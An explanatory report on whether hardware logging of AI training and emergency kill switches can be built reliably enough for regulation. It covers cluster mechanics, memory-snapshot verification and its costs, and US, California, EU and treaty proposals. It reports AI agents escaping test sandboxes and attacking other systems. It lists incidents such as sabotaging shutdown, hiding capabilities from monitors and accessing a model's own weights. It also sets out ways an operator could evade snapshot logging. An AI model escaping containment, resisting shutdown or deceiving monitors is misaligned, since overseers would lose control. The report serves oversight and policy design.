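# Hardware logging of AI training and emergency shutdown: can they be built reliably enough for regulation?

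## How large training runs work, and where logging and shutdown fit

Hardware logging of AI training means having the chips, or equipment around them, record what the chips computed while a company trained an AI model. Emergency shutdown means quickly stopping a training run, a model in use, a cluster of chips or a whole data centre. Both appear in proposals for regulating advanced AI, because the largest models need huge numbers of specialised chips, and a government can find and count chips far more easily than it can data or algorithms. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed how the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have approached the computing power used in training, and found that all three relied on figures reported by the companies themselves. A regulator could check those figures against a hardware record, and a shutdown system would let it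 act on what it found.

An AI chip here is a data-centre processor built for training and running neural networks, such as NVIDIA's H100. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). The operator is the company or state that runs the chips and must show that it follows the rules. The verifier is the regulator, foreign government or international body that checks this. Technical papers usually call the operator the "prover", a term that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes from computer security.

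### One training step across a cluster

A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each using a fresh batch of data. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains language models that use between 70 billion and 900 billion weights at a time. No single chip can hold that many, so engineers split the model across several chips.

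They make the cuts in several directions at once. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, set out the usual arrangement, as ByteDance uses it. Some chips hold the early layers of the network and others hold the later ones. Within a layer, several chips each hold a slice of the weights. The engineers then duplicate the whole arrangement and give each copy, or replica, different data to work on. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs. One step then runs as follows:

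1. Each replica takes its batch of data and passes it forward through the layers to produce predictions. Chips send partial results to the chips that hold the next layers.
2. The chips work backwards through the layers and compute gradients. A gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error.
3. Chips that hold the same part of the model in different replicas exchange their gradients and add them up.
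4. Each chip uses the sum to update its own share of the weights, and the next step begins.

At Meta's scale, a training step takes about 20 seconds. Because the chips have to exchange results within every step, one slow chip can leave thousands of others idle. Lin and colleagues studied 3,079 ByteDance jobs, each on at least 128 GPUs, and estimated that 42.5% of them ran at least 10% slower than they would have without such delays. Uneven division of the work was a more common cause than faulty servers, which were not a major one. If logging briefly freezes one chip, it may therefore delay all the others.

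Chips also fail often. Salpekar and colleagues put the rate at one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. If every chip has to stop and restart together, recovery takes up to 10 minutes, and the cluster does useful work only 44% of the time. Their alternative lets the healthy replicas continue while the damaged one recovers, which cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises useful time to 80%. Most large runs still make all chips wait for the slowest, but some no longer do, and those exceptions also complicate shutdown.

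Some runs also split the work among groups of chips that do different jobs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this setup for reinforcement learning, where a model improves by producing answers and receiving scores for them. One group of chips generates the answers, another scores them and a third updates the weights. A rule about "the chips used in training" would need to specify whether it covers all three groups.

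### Memory, host, firmware, scheduler and checkpoints

Each AI chip stores its share of the model's weights in high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory packaged beside the processor. The chip updates those weights at every training step, so the memory always holds a current piece of the model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes using this for monitoring, by having the chip copy part of its memory at random moments as evidence for a verifier.

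The chips sit in servers, and each server has a host computer with ordinary processors, memory and storage. The host loads data, starts work on the chips and writes results to disk. A ByteDance server, for instance, has eight GPUs, a few hundred processor cores and a few terabytes of ordinary memory.

Firmware is the low-level software that controls a device. According to NIST, the US standards agency, it differs from other software in that running programs cannot modify it. Firmware can restrict what owners do with their chips. Shavit notes that NVIDIA once used it to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs.

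The job scheduler is the program that assigns chips to jobs. ByteDance's scheduler gives each job exclusive use of a set of GPUs, all of the same type and as close together in the network as possible. Whoever controls the scheduler can normally end a job as well as start one.

A checkpoint is a full copy of the training state, saved so the operator can resume a run after a failure. It contains the weights, the running figures the update rule needs, and a marker for how far the run has got through the data. Meta's system writes one every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour. Operators have little reason to keep checkpoints for long, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends keeping the last three and deleting the rest automatically. A verifier who wants the history of a run would therefore have to require the operator to keep a much fuller record. Shavit calls this record a training transcript,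 and it consists of the data, the settings and a series of intermediate checkpoints.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone with a piece of data can compute from it. Nobody has a practical way to construct different data with the same hash. An operator can therefore hand over the hash of a set of weights while keeping the weights secret. If a dispute arises later, the operator produces the weights and the verifier computes their hash. A match shows that these weights are the ones originally hashed.

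A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has changed it since. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Chipmakers sign their firmware this way. The H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture and checks the signature on its firmware when it starts up, so an owner cannot simply load their own version.

In attestation, a device measures its own firmware, typically by hashing it, and signs the result. The *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, gives the example of a bank whose system might refuse to deal with another system that is not in a known good state. For GPUs, NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists fields that include the driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements match the reference values, and whether the report contains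 the same random number as the request. Checking the random number prevents an old report from being passed off as new.

Attestation of this kind shows which firmware a chip is running, but not what the chip computed. A failed check also does not prove tampering. According to an NVIDIA advisory, a legitimate repair that permanently switches off faulty memory channels on some H100-generation GPUs changes the measurements and makes attestation fail under older drivers. A regulator that treated every failure as a violation would therefore wrongly accuse some operators who had only repaired their chips.

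### What "logging" can mean

Operators already log training extensively in software. ByteDance's profiling tool samples 10% of training steps and records when each operation began and ended. Meta collects traces from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds to find which machine is holding up a job. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate faults, Meta's tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. The data takes up less than 1 MB per GPU, and Salpekar and colleagues report no effect on training speed. These results suggest that logging at scale adds little overhead, but they don't show that an outsider could trust the logs, because the operator writes and stores them and can edit or delete them.

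Hardware readings are another kind of log. An H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power use. Operators use such signals for maintenance. For example, the system in *Guard* (2026) monitors hardware and network signals across thousands of GPUs to find machines that have become slow. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that the user can control and reset the counters. They argue that regulation would need "secure meters", which count similar things but which the user cannot reset.

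Most proposals for regulation need a record that convinces a verifier who does not trust the operator. Designers of such records start by asking what the operator could fake. *Training Witnesses* (2026) assumes a malicious operator who controls the training script, data, memory and storage, and can do anything except break the cryptography. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes that the operator controls the workload, number formats and clock speeds, and that the verifier trusts one electricity meter outside the chip. Even a perfectly accurate meter cannot confirm that the declared computation ran, so the verifier needs a separate check for that.

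In the rest of the report, "record" or "evidence" means something made for a distrustful verifier, unless the text says otherwise.

### What "shutdown" can mean

The mildest form of shutdown is ending a job. An engineer, the scheduler or a cloud provider stops the program, which frees the chips for other work. Cloud providers can already suspend a customer's account, but this does not stop chips that an operator owns and houses itself. The latest checkpoint stays in storage, so anyone with access to it and enough chips can resume the run, losing perhaps half an hour of work.

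Disabling a chip goes further by preventing it from running any job. Designs for this put an off-switch in the chip's circuitry or firmware. The switch usually stops the chip unless the chip keeps receiving signed permission to run.

Cutting power to a site stops everything there, including work unrelated to the emergency. High-bandwidth memory loses its contents without power, but checkpoints on disk survive.

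None of these measures can recall a model after its weights have left the data center. Shavit notes that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Stopping a model in use is therefore a separate problem from stopping a training run, and it may involve many sites.

Meta's fault-tolerant design makes a training run harder to shut down. Disabling one chip in a fully synchronous run halts all the others, at least until the operator swaps in a spare, but in Meta's system it removes one replica for a few minutes while the rest keep training. An order to stop would have to reach chips in every replica, or the software that coordinates them. In a cluster where something breaks every 18 minutes, a job that has stopped may only have crashed, and it may be about to restart.

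### Who the system has to withstand

How good the evidence must be depends on the operator. A cooperative company wants to comply, and its violations are mostly honest mistakes, so its own logs, with some auditing, may be enough.

A company hiding a violation is harder to guard against. Ansari expects it to attack the logic of the system more than the physical chip. It might modify weakly protected firmware or rearrange its work so that training looks like something else. In principle, signed firmware and start-up checks address much of this. Ansari ranks well-resourced groups outside government one threat level higher, since they could buy equipment to disturb a chip's voltage at the right instant or work out its secret keys from its power use.

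A state may also have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits with an ion beam. Ansari considers this impractical across thousands of chips and worries more about a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. Against states, Ansari argues for tamper-evident hardware, where interference leaves traces an inspector can find, even if nothing prevents it. O'Gara and colleagues see a limit to how thorough inspections can be and would ideally have chips that block tampering. They also warn that the secure areas in today's chips were not designed for an untrusted owner who has unsupervised access to the hardware. Much of the later argument about readiness depends on this disagreement, because tamper-evident hardware requires inspectors to get access, and chips that resist a state's laboratories may take years to develop.

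Shavit's proposal assumes a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography. Such an operator would gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the same idea for AI agreements between parties with little trust in each other. The assumption makes the verifier's task much easier, because the system only has to make cheating likely to be caught, rather than impossible. Shavit also treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

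A high chance of detection deters companies that fear prosecution and states that value a treaty. It is much less useful for shutdown, because detection will not stop the chips of an operator that openly ignores an emergency order.

### From record to judgement, and from alarm to stop

For a record to be useful, something has to capture what the chip does as it runs and keep the operator from altering or hiding the result. The verifier then has to work out what the record means, which is difficult. In Shavit's scheme, a single chip's share of the weights is useless by itself, because the verifier does not know the other shares or even how many there are. The share becomes evidence only when the verifier can match it to a full account of a training run.

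An emergency shutdown takes four steps. Someone has to notice the danger, someone with authority has to order a stop, the order has to take effect on the right machines, and someone has to confirm that the work has ended and has not resumed elsewhere.

Training logs are probably too slow to trigger an emergency shutdown. The goal in Shavit's worked example is to catch a prohibited run within 30 days of its end. More frequent sampling could catch one earlier, but an emergency may leave only hours or minutes to respond.

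## What bills, laws and treaty proposals would require

US lawmakers spent much of the second half of 2026 on emergency shutdown, after AI agents (systems that use an AI model to take actions by themselves) escaped from test environments that summer and attacked other organisations' systems. The resulting bills deal mostly with models that customers already use, and much less with training. Treaty proposals rely on hardware records of training far more than the US bills do.

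### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) is the most detailed text. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would apply to AI systems built with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A system would be covered only if the company operates it, offers it to outside customers, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter.

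Because of the revenue test, the bill would impose no duty on a company for a very large model it had trained but not yet sold access to, however dangerous the model was. The bill might also not cover a newly released model, which would have had no revenue the year before, unless the Secretary treated a whole family of models as one technology.

Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The text does not mention training runs. "Shut down" could perhaps cover them, but all the surrounding text suggests that a commercial service is meant. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability, or moving customers back to an earlier version.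 A company can do all of this in software on its own service, without special chips.

The Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could order a stop after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's explainer *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the department would get no direct access to developers' servers.

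Before giving an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from unintended conduct would qualify. So would several events that could occur before any harm, including sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a system hiding its capabilities from a monitor, or a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The bill's remedies are poorly suited to the last of these, because they work on the company's own service and would not reach a copy running elsewhere.

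The bill does not count events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" as covered incidents. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. The exemption makes sense, since testers want to see bad behaviour, but it might also cover the kind of incident that led to the bill. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* presents the bill as a response to an OpenAI model that broke out of a testing sandbox and attacked another company. The bill defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment, so in an emergency the government could argue that the exemption ended once the model got out, while a company could argue that the whole episode was part of a test.

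The bill sets no deadline in minutes or hours for the stop itself. After an order, the company must "as soon as practicable" preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not decide within five days of the request, it is considered refused. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company that disobeys an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company at the bill's minimum revenue, 25 days at the maximum fine would equal a year's income from the system.

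The provisions on testing are weaker and require no drill in advance. Officials would verify compliance by audit, operating data, on-site inspection or other forensic work, but only after a company had confirmed that it had carried out an order. The rule requiring a shutdown capability is due 90 days after enactment, before the standards for shutting systems down, which are voluntary and due after 180 days.

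Under the bill, a violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency because of a software bug might therefore face no penalty.

### The AI Emergency Button Act

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, Anews reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). As Kennedy describes the bill, the company would decide when to use the switch, and the government would have no power to order a shutdown. His description includes no time limit or test.

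On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. He argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy rejected this as another delay.

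Paul's worry about scope is reasonable if the duty applies to every product that contains AI. It is a weaker objection to the House bill, because the bill's cost and revenue thresholds would exclude nearly all such products. However, a hospital that relied on a covered model could still lose access to it.

The bill had poor prospects even before the objection. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the three AI bills in the Senate, which included Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterm elections.

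Two more House bills came in September. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have NIST develop standards, guidelines and best practices for controlling AI agents. It has drawn less notice than the kill-switch bills, but it could supply the description of a working control that they lack.

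In mid-November, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) still treated the kill-switch bills as proposals. Their guide, *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), notes that emergency shutdown is already widespread and standardised in industrial facilities such as refineries and chemical plants. AI has no equivalent established practice that a bill could cite.

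### California's order and report

California has gone further than Congress on testing, though only by requesting a report. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It does not require any company to build a kill switch, although news coverage often calls it a kill-switch order. It told a state agency to report by 16 November on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of several changes to state law. One was a kill switch for frontier models (the most capable ones), with ongoing checks by an independent verification organisation that it works. Another would place such organisations inside the laboratories for periodic audits. The order revived parts of a bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, as CalMatters noted in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

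The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown. According to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, from UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order.

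California's trigger is broader than the federal one in that the state could act on an imminent threat, whereas the House bill requires a finding that an incident has already happened. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would use the power when a company refuses to contain its own system, so some time would pass while officials waited to see what the company did.

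Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut models down. This requirement is the most relevant to reliability because a demonstration can reveal faults before an emergency. Its value would depend on the test conditions, which a statute or a later standard would have to specify. A company might pass by switching off one model on one cluster at a quiet hour, which is much easier than stopping the same model at several sites while customers are connected and agents are partway through their work.

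Finding independent, certified testers is another difficulty. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relations with the companies so that the work continues. The report proposes licensing auditors, allowing the state to revoke licences, and considering having officials assign the audits. Newsom's order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria by which verification organisations can apply. If a law required certified testing of kill switches before then, there would be no certified testers to do it.

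The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes proposals for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and for a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

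A cap of this kind is harder to check than a kill switch. An inspector can watch a model stop answering, but chips doing AI-led research look much like chips doing other AI work. The state would have to accept the company's figures, audit its job records, or find a technical way to determine what the chips had been doing. Neither the announcement nor the press coverage mentions hardware records, so the first two options seem more likely.

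These recommendations are not binding. UA.News notes that they need legislation and that California has no such shutdown power today. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December 2026, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, would likely be the governor who signs or vetoes them.

### Who should be able to order a stop

Kennedy would leave the decision with the company. A company knows its own systems best and can act without waiting for an official to understand the problem. But it loses money with every hour of shutdown, and it may be reluctant to admit that its model is out of control. Newsom accuses the Trump administration of failing to provide any meaningful oversight and of leaving "the fox to guard the henhouse" by letting companies regulate AI. His officials describe Washington's approach as voluntary.

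The House bill would let the Trump administration decide when to order a shutdown, which The Next Web calls "the catch." A government could threaten a shutdown to punish a company it disliked. The bill offers some protection through court review, a proportionality rule and a report to Congress after each order. But an order stands while the company appeals, so these safeguards would mostly work after the shutdown. California's proposal would let a developer seek an injunction, so a judge could intervene sooner, but the injunction could allow a restart while the danger continues.

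Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that businesses' workflows could break overnight if a model disappeared, and that a shutdown switch could cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. Many businesses also have no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. This was true for 79% of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks, which had forecast 60%. Kiteworks sells security software and has an interest in such a finding, but the result suggests that customers could not be relied on to stop agents that a developer had lost track of.

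Opinion polls give lawmakers a reason to act, but they don't settle who should have the power to shut AI down. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. The article says it is still dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified.

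Legal authority is also useful only if officials can direct it at someone able to act. Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish the developer of a system from the "intervention owner", who has technical control over a particular way of stopping it and might be a cloud company, a network operator or the owner of a data centre. Blocking an account or an internet address could be enough to stop a criminal misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require several intervention owners to act together. Officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and whom to call.

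Orders under the House bill go to the company that offers the model, so the bill fits the first case much better than the second. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point made a similar point to ITPro, saying that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

### Logs and stop functions in enacted law

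California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in 2026. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices in implementing it will matter well beyond California. The law requires frontier companies to file safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and to report critical safety incidents. The companies write these documents themselves. Governor Newsom's order asked whether independent organisations should verify them, so the law is still far from requiring evidence that a company could not alter.

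Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. These include many systems used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. The logs should help people trace how a system behaved and spot when it became dangerous. They cover the system in operation, and the provider can produce them with ordinary software. They would not show which data or how much computing power went into training the model.

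Article 14 of the same law, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system day to day be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The US bills don't mention a safe state, which is a useful requirement because halting a system that controls machinery at the wrong moment can be dangerous. But Article 14 sets no time limit, and it covers stopping only one application, so the underlying model can keep running for everyone else.

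The US measure closest to chip hardware is the Chip Security Act, which in early December 2026 won clearance to go into the annual defence bill. It concerns the location of chips, which does not reveal what they have computed. Knowing that a chip is still in the country to which its maker sold it helps against smuggling, and a regulator has to find chips before it can monitor them.

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires hardware logging of training, so a regulator could not use either law as a model for such a requirement. Ansari's review of EU, US and UK rules also suggests that they do not require it, but does not establish whether other countries do.

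### Treaty proposals

A treaty that limited AI training would depend on verification much more than any of the US bills would, because rival states have little reason to trust each other's reported figures. Shavit's scheme and the later work on verifying international agreements are research proposals that no state is required to adopt.

Some treaty proposals also assume a "pause button" for computing power that would let the parties halt large training runs when they agreed that the danger was too great. The button would have to work at sites that each government controls with its own guards and engineers. A state could ignore a button that only sends an instruction, but if the button disables the chips directly, every state has to trust that its rivals cannot press it alone. The House bill avoids this problem by relying on fines and courts, which work on companies but not on foreign governments.

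The table sets out the technical assumption behind each instrument and whether it includes a standard that an engineer could test against.

| Instrument and status | Function demanded | Technical assumption | Measurable standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, House bill | Stop inference and user access, or shut the system down, on a federal order | The company still controls every running copy | No. "As soon as practicable"; shutdown standards are voluntary |
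| AI Emergency Button Act, Senate bill | A kill switch that the company controls | A single model can have an effective switch | None in Kennedy's account |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, House bill | NIST standards for controlling agents | Engineers can define good control of agents | Left to NIST |
| Executive Order N-9-26, in force | Advice on a kill switch with ongoing independent checks | Outsiders can test whether the switch works | No. It asks whether the idea is feasible |
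| California report, recommendations only | Shutdown on a state order, demonstrated in advance; caps on AI-led AI development | A demonstration predicts performance in an emergency; the state can learn what chips are used for | Left to later legislation and standards |
| EU AI Act, Article 12, enacted | Automatic event logs for high-risk systems | Software logs are good enough | No standard for training records |
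| EU AI Act, Article 14, enacted | A stop function for the people overseeing the system | The system has a safe state to halt in | No time limit |
| Treaty proposals, not adopted | Verified limits on training, sometimes with a pause button | Records and switches hold up against a state | Depends on methods still in research |

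## Recording the contents of chip memory during training

Shavit (2023) proposes copying part of a chip's memory at random moments. This has an advantage over software logs because chips must hold a model's weights to train it, whereas an operator can falsify a log without changing the training run.

### How a snapshot works

1. On every clock cycle, the firmware has a tiny chance of interrupting the chip and freezing its work. In Shavit's worked example, each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days.
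2. The chip sends a copy of its weights to the host computer, and the operator puts the copy into long-term storage.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the same region of memory.
4. The firmware saves the hash on the chip, in storage that nothing else can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and stays frozen until the server confirms receipt.
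5. Months later, perhaps, the verifier takes the hash and asks the operator for the weights that match it.

The operator keeps the full copy of the chip's memory, and the verifier needs only its hash. With 32-byte hashes and a snapshot every ten days, a chip would produce little more than a kilobyte of hashes a year. Storing the hashes on the chip suits a data centre with no outside connection, but an inspector then needs physical access to the chip to read them. Sending them to a server avoids the visit but makes training depend on that server. If the server went offline, the next chip to take a snapshot would stay frozen, and the chips working with it would soon be waiting too.

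The firmware must be able to interrupt any program, read the chip's memory and run hashing code on the chip's own processor. The chip must refuse unsigned firmware and also old signed versions, since chipmakers have already signed versions that log nothing. If a chip lacks some of these features, Shavit suggests pairing it permanently with a host processor that has them. Many chips sold before logging is required might be impossible to upgrade.

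### Why the timing has to be random

An operator with brief warning of a snapshot could swap the real weights in memory for harmless ones. If the link between chip and host carries 64 GB a second in each direction, swapping 80 GB of memory would take about 1.25 seconds, and swapping a few gigabytes of weights would take less than a tenth of a second.

Giving every clock cycle the same small chance of triggering a snapshot solves this, because the operator cannot use the time of the last snapshot to predict the next. The random numbers have to come from inside the chip or from another source that the operator can neither predict nor influence.

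Shavit also considers letting a trusted server decide when to take snapshots, which could take up far less training time. If all the chips in a run froze together once every ten days, the run would lose a few seconds in that time, instead of stopping for one chip after another all day. But the operator controls the network inside its own data centre, so it could delay the server's signal while it swapped the weights. Chips could perhaps calculate shared snapshot times from a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key from one chip could predict the snapshots on all of them.

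### Why one chip's share can identify a whole run

A chip's share of the weights, called a shard, contains millions or billions of numbers. Shavit calculates that even if each number is rounded to a single binary digit, there are far more than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible shards. The shard in memory depends almost entirely on the run's starting values, its settings, the training data, and the order in which the chips processed that data. Two different runs have practically no chance of producing the same shard by accident.

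The verifier therefore does not have to collect the whole model. A true account of the run has to reproduce the shard from the snapshot, which an account of a different run will not do. It is harder to say whether an operator could deliberately construct a false account that reproduces the right shard, and the answer depends on how the verifier checks the account.

### The cost at 100,000 chips

The figures in this part are calculated, not measured. If 100,000 chips with 80 GB of memory each take one snapshot every ten days on average, they produce 10,000 snapshots a day, or one every 8.6 seconds. Storing the full contents of memory each time would take 800 TB a day.

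The running time lost depends mainly on what has to happen before the chip can resume. The table's H100 figures are based on reading memory at 3.35 TB a second and sending data to the host at 64 GB a second. These are nominal peak speeds, which real systems rarely reach. The figures for a newer chip are based on 288 GB of memory, read at 8 TB a second and sent to the host at 128 GB a second, which is roughly the specification of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra generation. The third column is for the case where every chip in the run waits for the frozen one.

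| Work done while the chip is frozen | Length of freeze | Running time lost | New data per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100: read and hash all 80 GB | 24 milliseconds | 0.3% | Under 1 MB of hashes |
| H100: copy all 80 GB to the host | 1.25 seconds | 14% | 800 TB |
| H100: copy only 4 GB to the host | 63 milliseconds | 0.7% | 40 TB |
| Newer chip: read and hash all 288 GB | 36 milliseconds | 0.4% | Under 1 MB of hashes |
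| Newer chip: copy all 288 GB to the host | 2.25 seconds | 26% | 2,900 TB |

Losing 14% of the throughput of a cluster this size would be like switching off 14,000 chips. Shavit thinks operators would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% one, and adds that demanding verification measures have made states less likely to comply with arms control agreements. Pausing the run to copy the whole memory therefore seems to slow training too much, and the slowdown gets worse on newer chips if their memory grows faster than the bandwidth of their links to the host.

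The 14% loss is close to a worst case. Meta's replicas, for example, work separately for most of each 20-second step. About 2.3 snapshots would occur during each step. When they occur in different replicas, their delays overlap, so the step takes 1.25 seconds longer instead of two or three times that. With 15 replicas, the average loss would be closer to 7%.

The verifier could also ask for fewer snapshots. At a rate of 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip that trains for 30 days has a 95% chance of recording at least one. At 0.01 a day, the chance drops to 26%, while the overhead of copying the whole memory drops from 14% to 1.4%. The verifier would then have to inspect nearly four times as many chips to have the same chance of catching a violation. That may be a good trade-off where inspection is cheap and access is easy, but a poor one between rival states.

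Larger clusters need an adjustment like this. At the original rate, a million synchronised chips would take a snapshot every 0.86 seconds, which is less time than it takes to copy one chip's memory, so the run would make no progress.

Storage is a smaller problem, but the operator has to keep each copy until the verifier has had a chance to ask for it. Thirty days of full copies from the H100 cluster would fill 24,000 TB. The operator can't just keep ordinary checkpoints and recreate the missing weights later, because small differences in how chips do arithmetic would probably change some of the numbers, and then the hash would not match.

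### Faster hashing, smaller copies and copying in the background

The 24-millisecond figure is correct only if the chip can hash data as fast as it can read it. Shavit says that hashing adds little overhead if the firmware can use the chip's main processor, but gives no speed. At 100 GB a second, hashing 80 GB would take 0.8 seconds and use 9% of running time. Firmware could speed this up by dividing the memory into blocks, hashing thousands of them at once and then hashing the results together. This would also let the operator later reveal one block without revealing the rest.

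Copying only the weights helps much more. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 run, which trained a model with 405 billion weights on 16,384 GPUs, needed only 4 GB of checkpoint data per GPU, leaving the other 76 GB for gradients and temporary results. At 4 GB a snapshot, a run loses less than 1% of its time even if every chip waits for the copy. However, the firmware then has to identify which 4 GB to copy.

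The chip could also resume before the copy is finished, but the training program may then overwrite memory that the chip has not yet copied. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2024) explain in *PARALLELGPUOS* that ordinary processors have hardware to detect such changes and preserve the old contents, but GPUs do not. Their software does this instead, by intercepting each operation before it reaches the GPU, working out which memory it will change, and saving that memory first. On an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, the software stopped the program for less than a millisecond before copying in the background. It identified the affected memory correctly in every application they tested.

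This is encouraging for the overhead, but the software runs on the host, which the operator controls. A dishonest operator could change the software or write programs designed to make it record the wrong contents. It would be safer to hash the memory while the chip is frozen and copy it in the background afterwards. If the operator altered the copy, the verifier would notice that it no longer matched the hash. The operator would also have a good reason to make the copying work properly, since a damaged copy would leave it unable to show what contents produced a genuine hash.

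### Measured costs of copying GPU memory

Existing tools can copy a GPU's entire state, but they are much slower than the arithmetic above suggests. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) uses a feature of NVIDIA's driver to save running programs without changing them. On an H100, copying the 58 GB in use while training GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, took about 28 seconds. This is about 2 GB a second, one thirtieth of the speed assumed in the table. Restoring the memory took another 11 seconds, and saving the complete program to disk took 89 seconds in total.

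At 10,000 snapshots a day, 28-second freezes would add more than three days of waiting to every day of training. But the NVIDIA tool was not designed for this purpose. It releases the GPU completely after the copy so that another program can use it, whereas a snapshot for a verifier could leave the contents in place. Huang and colleagues also found the driver's tool slower than another method of stopping and copying, so the 28 seconds is probably due more to the software than to the hardware.

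The tool also waits for the GPU's current operations to finish, and Stoyanov and colleagues' system cancels the snapshot if this takes more than ten seconds. An operator could therefore avoid a snapshot by keeping one operation running longer than that, so Shavit's firmware would need to interrupt operations partway through. When Stoyanov and colleagues wrote, the tool could not handle jobs that used NVIDIA's standard library for communication between chips. It could save the state of several GPUs in one server, but not of a large training run spread over many servers.

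Ordinary checkpoints are a useful comparison because operators already make them. For the Llama run, Epoch AI estimates that the best schedule would be a 2.5-second save every four minutes. Saving would take about 1% of running time, or 2.1% including recovery from failures. Copying the data to the memory of four other GPUs instead would cut each save to 0.32 seconds. These are estimates from a model of the run, and Meta's newer system saves much less often.

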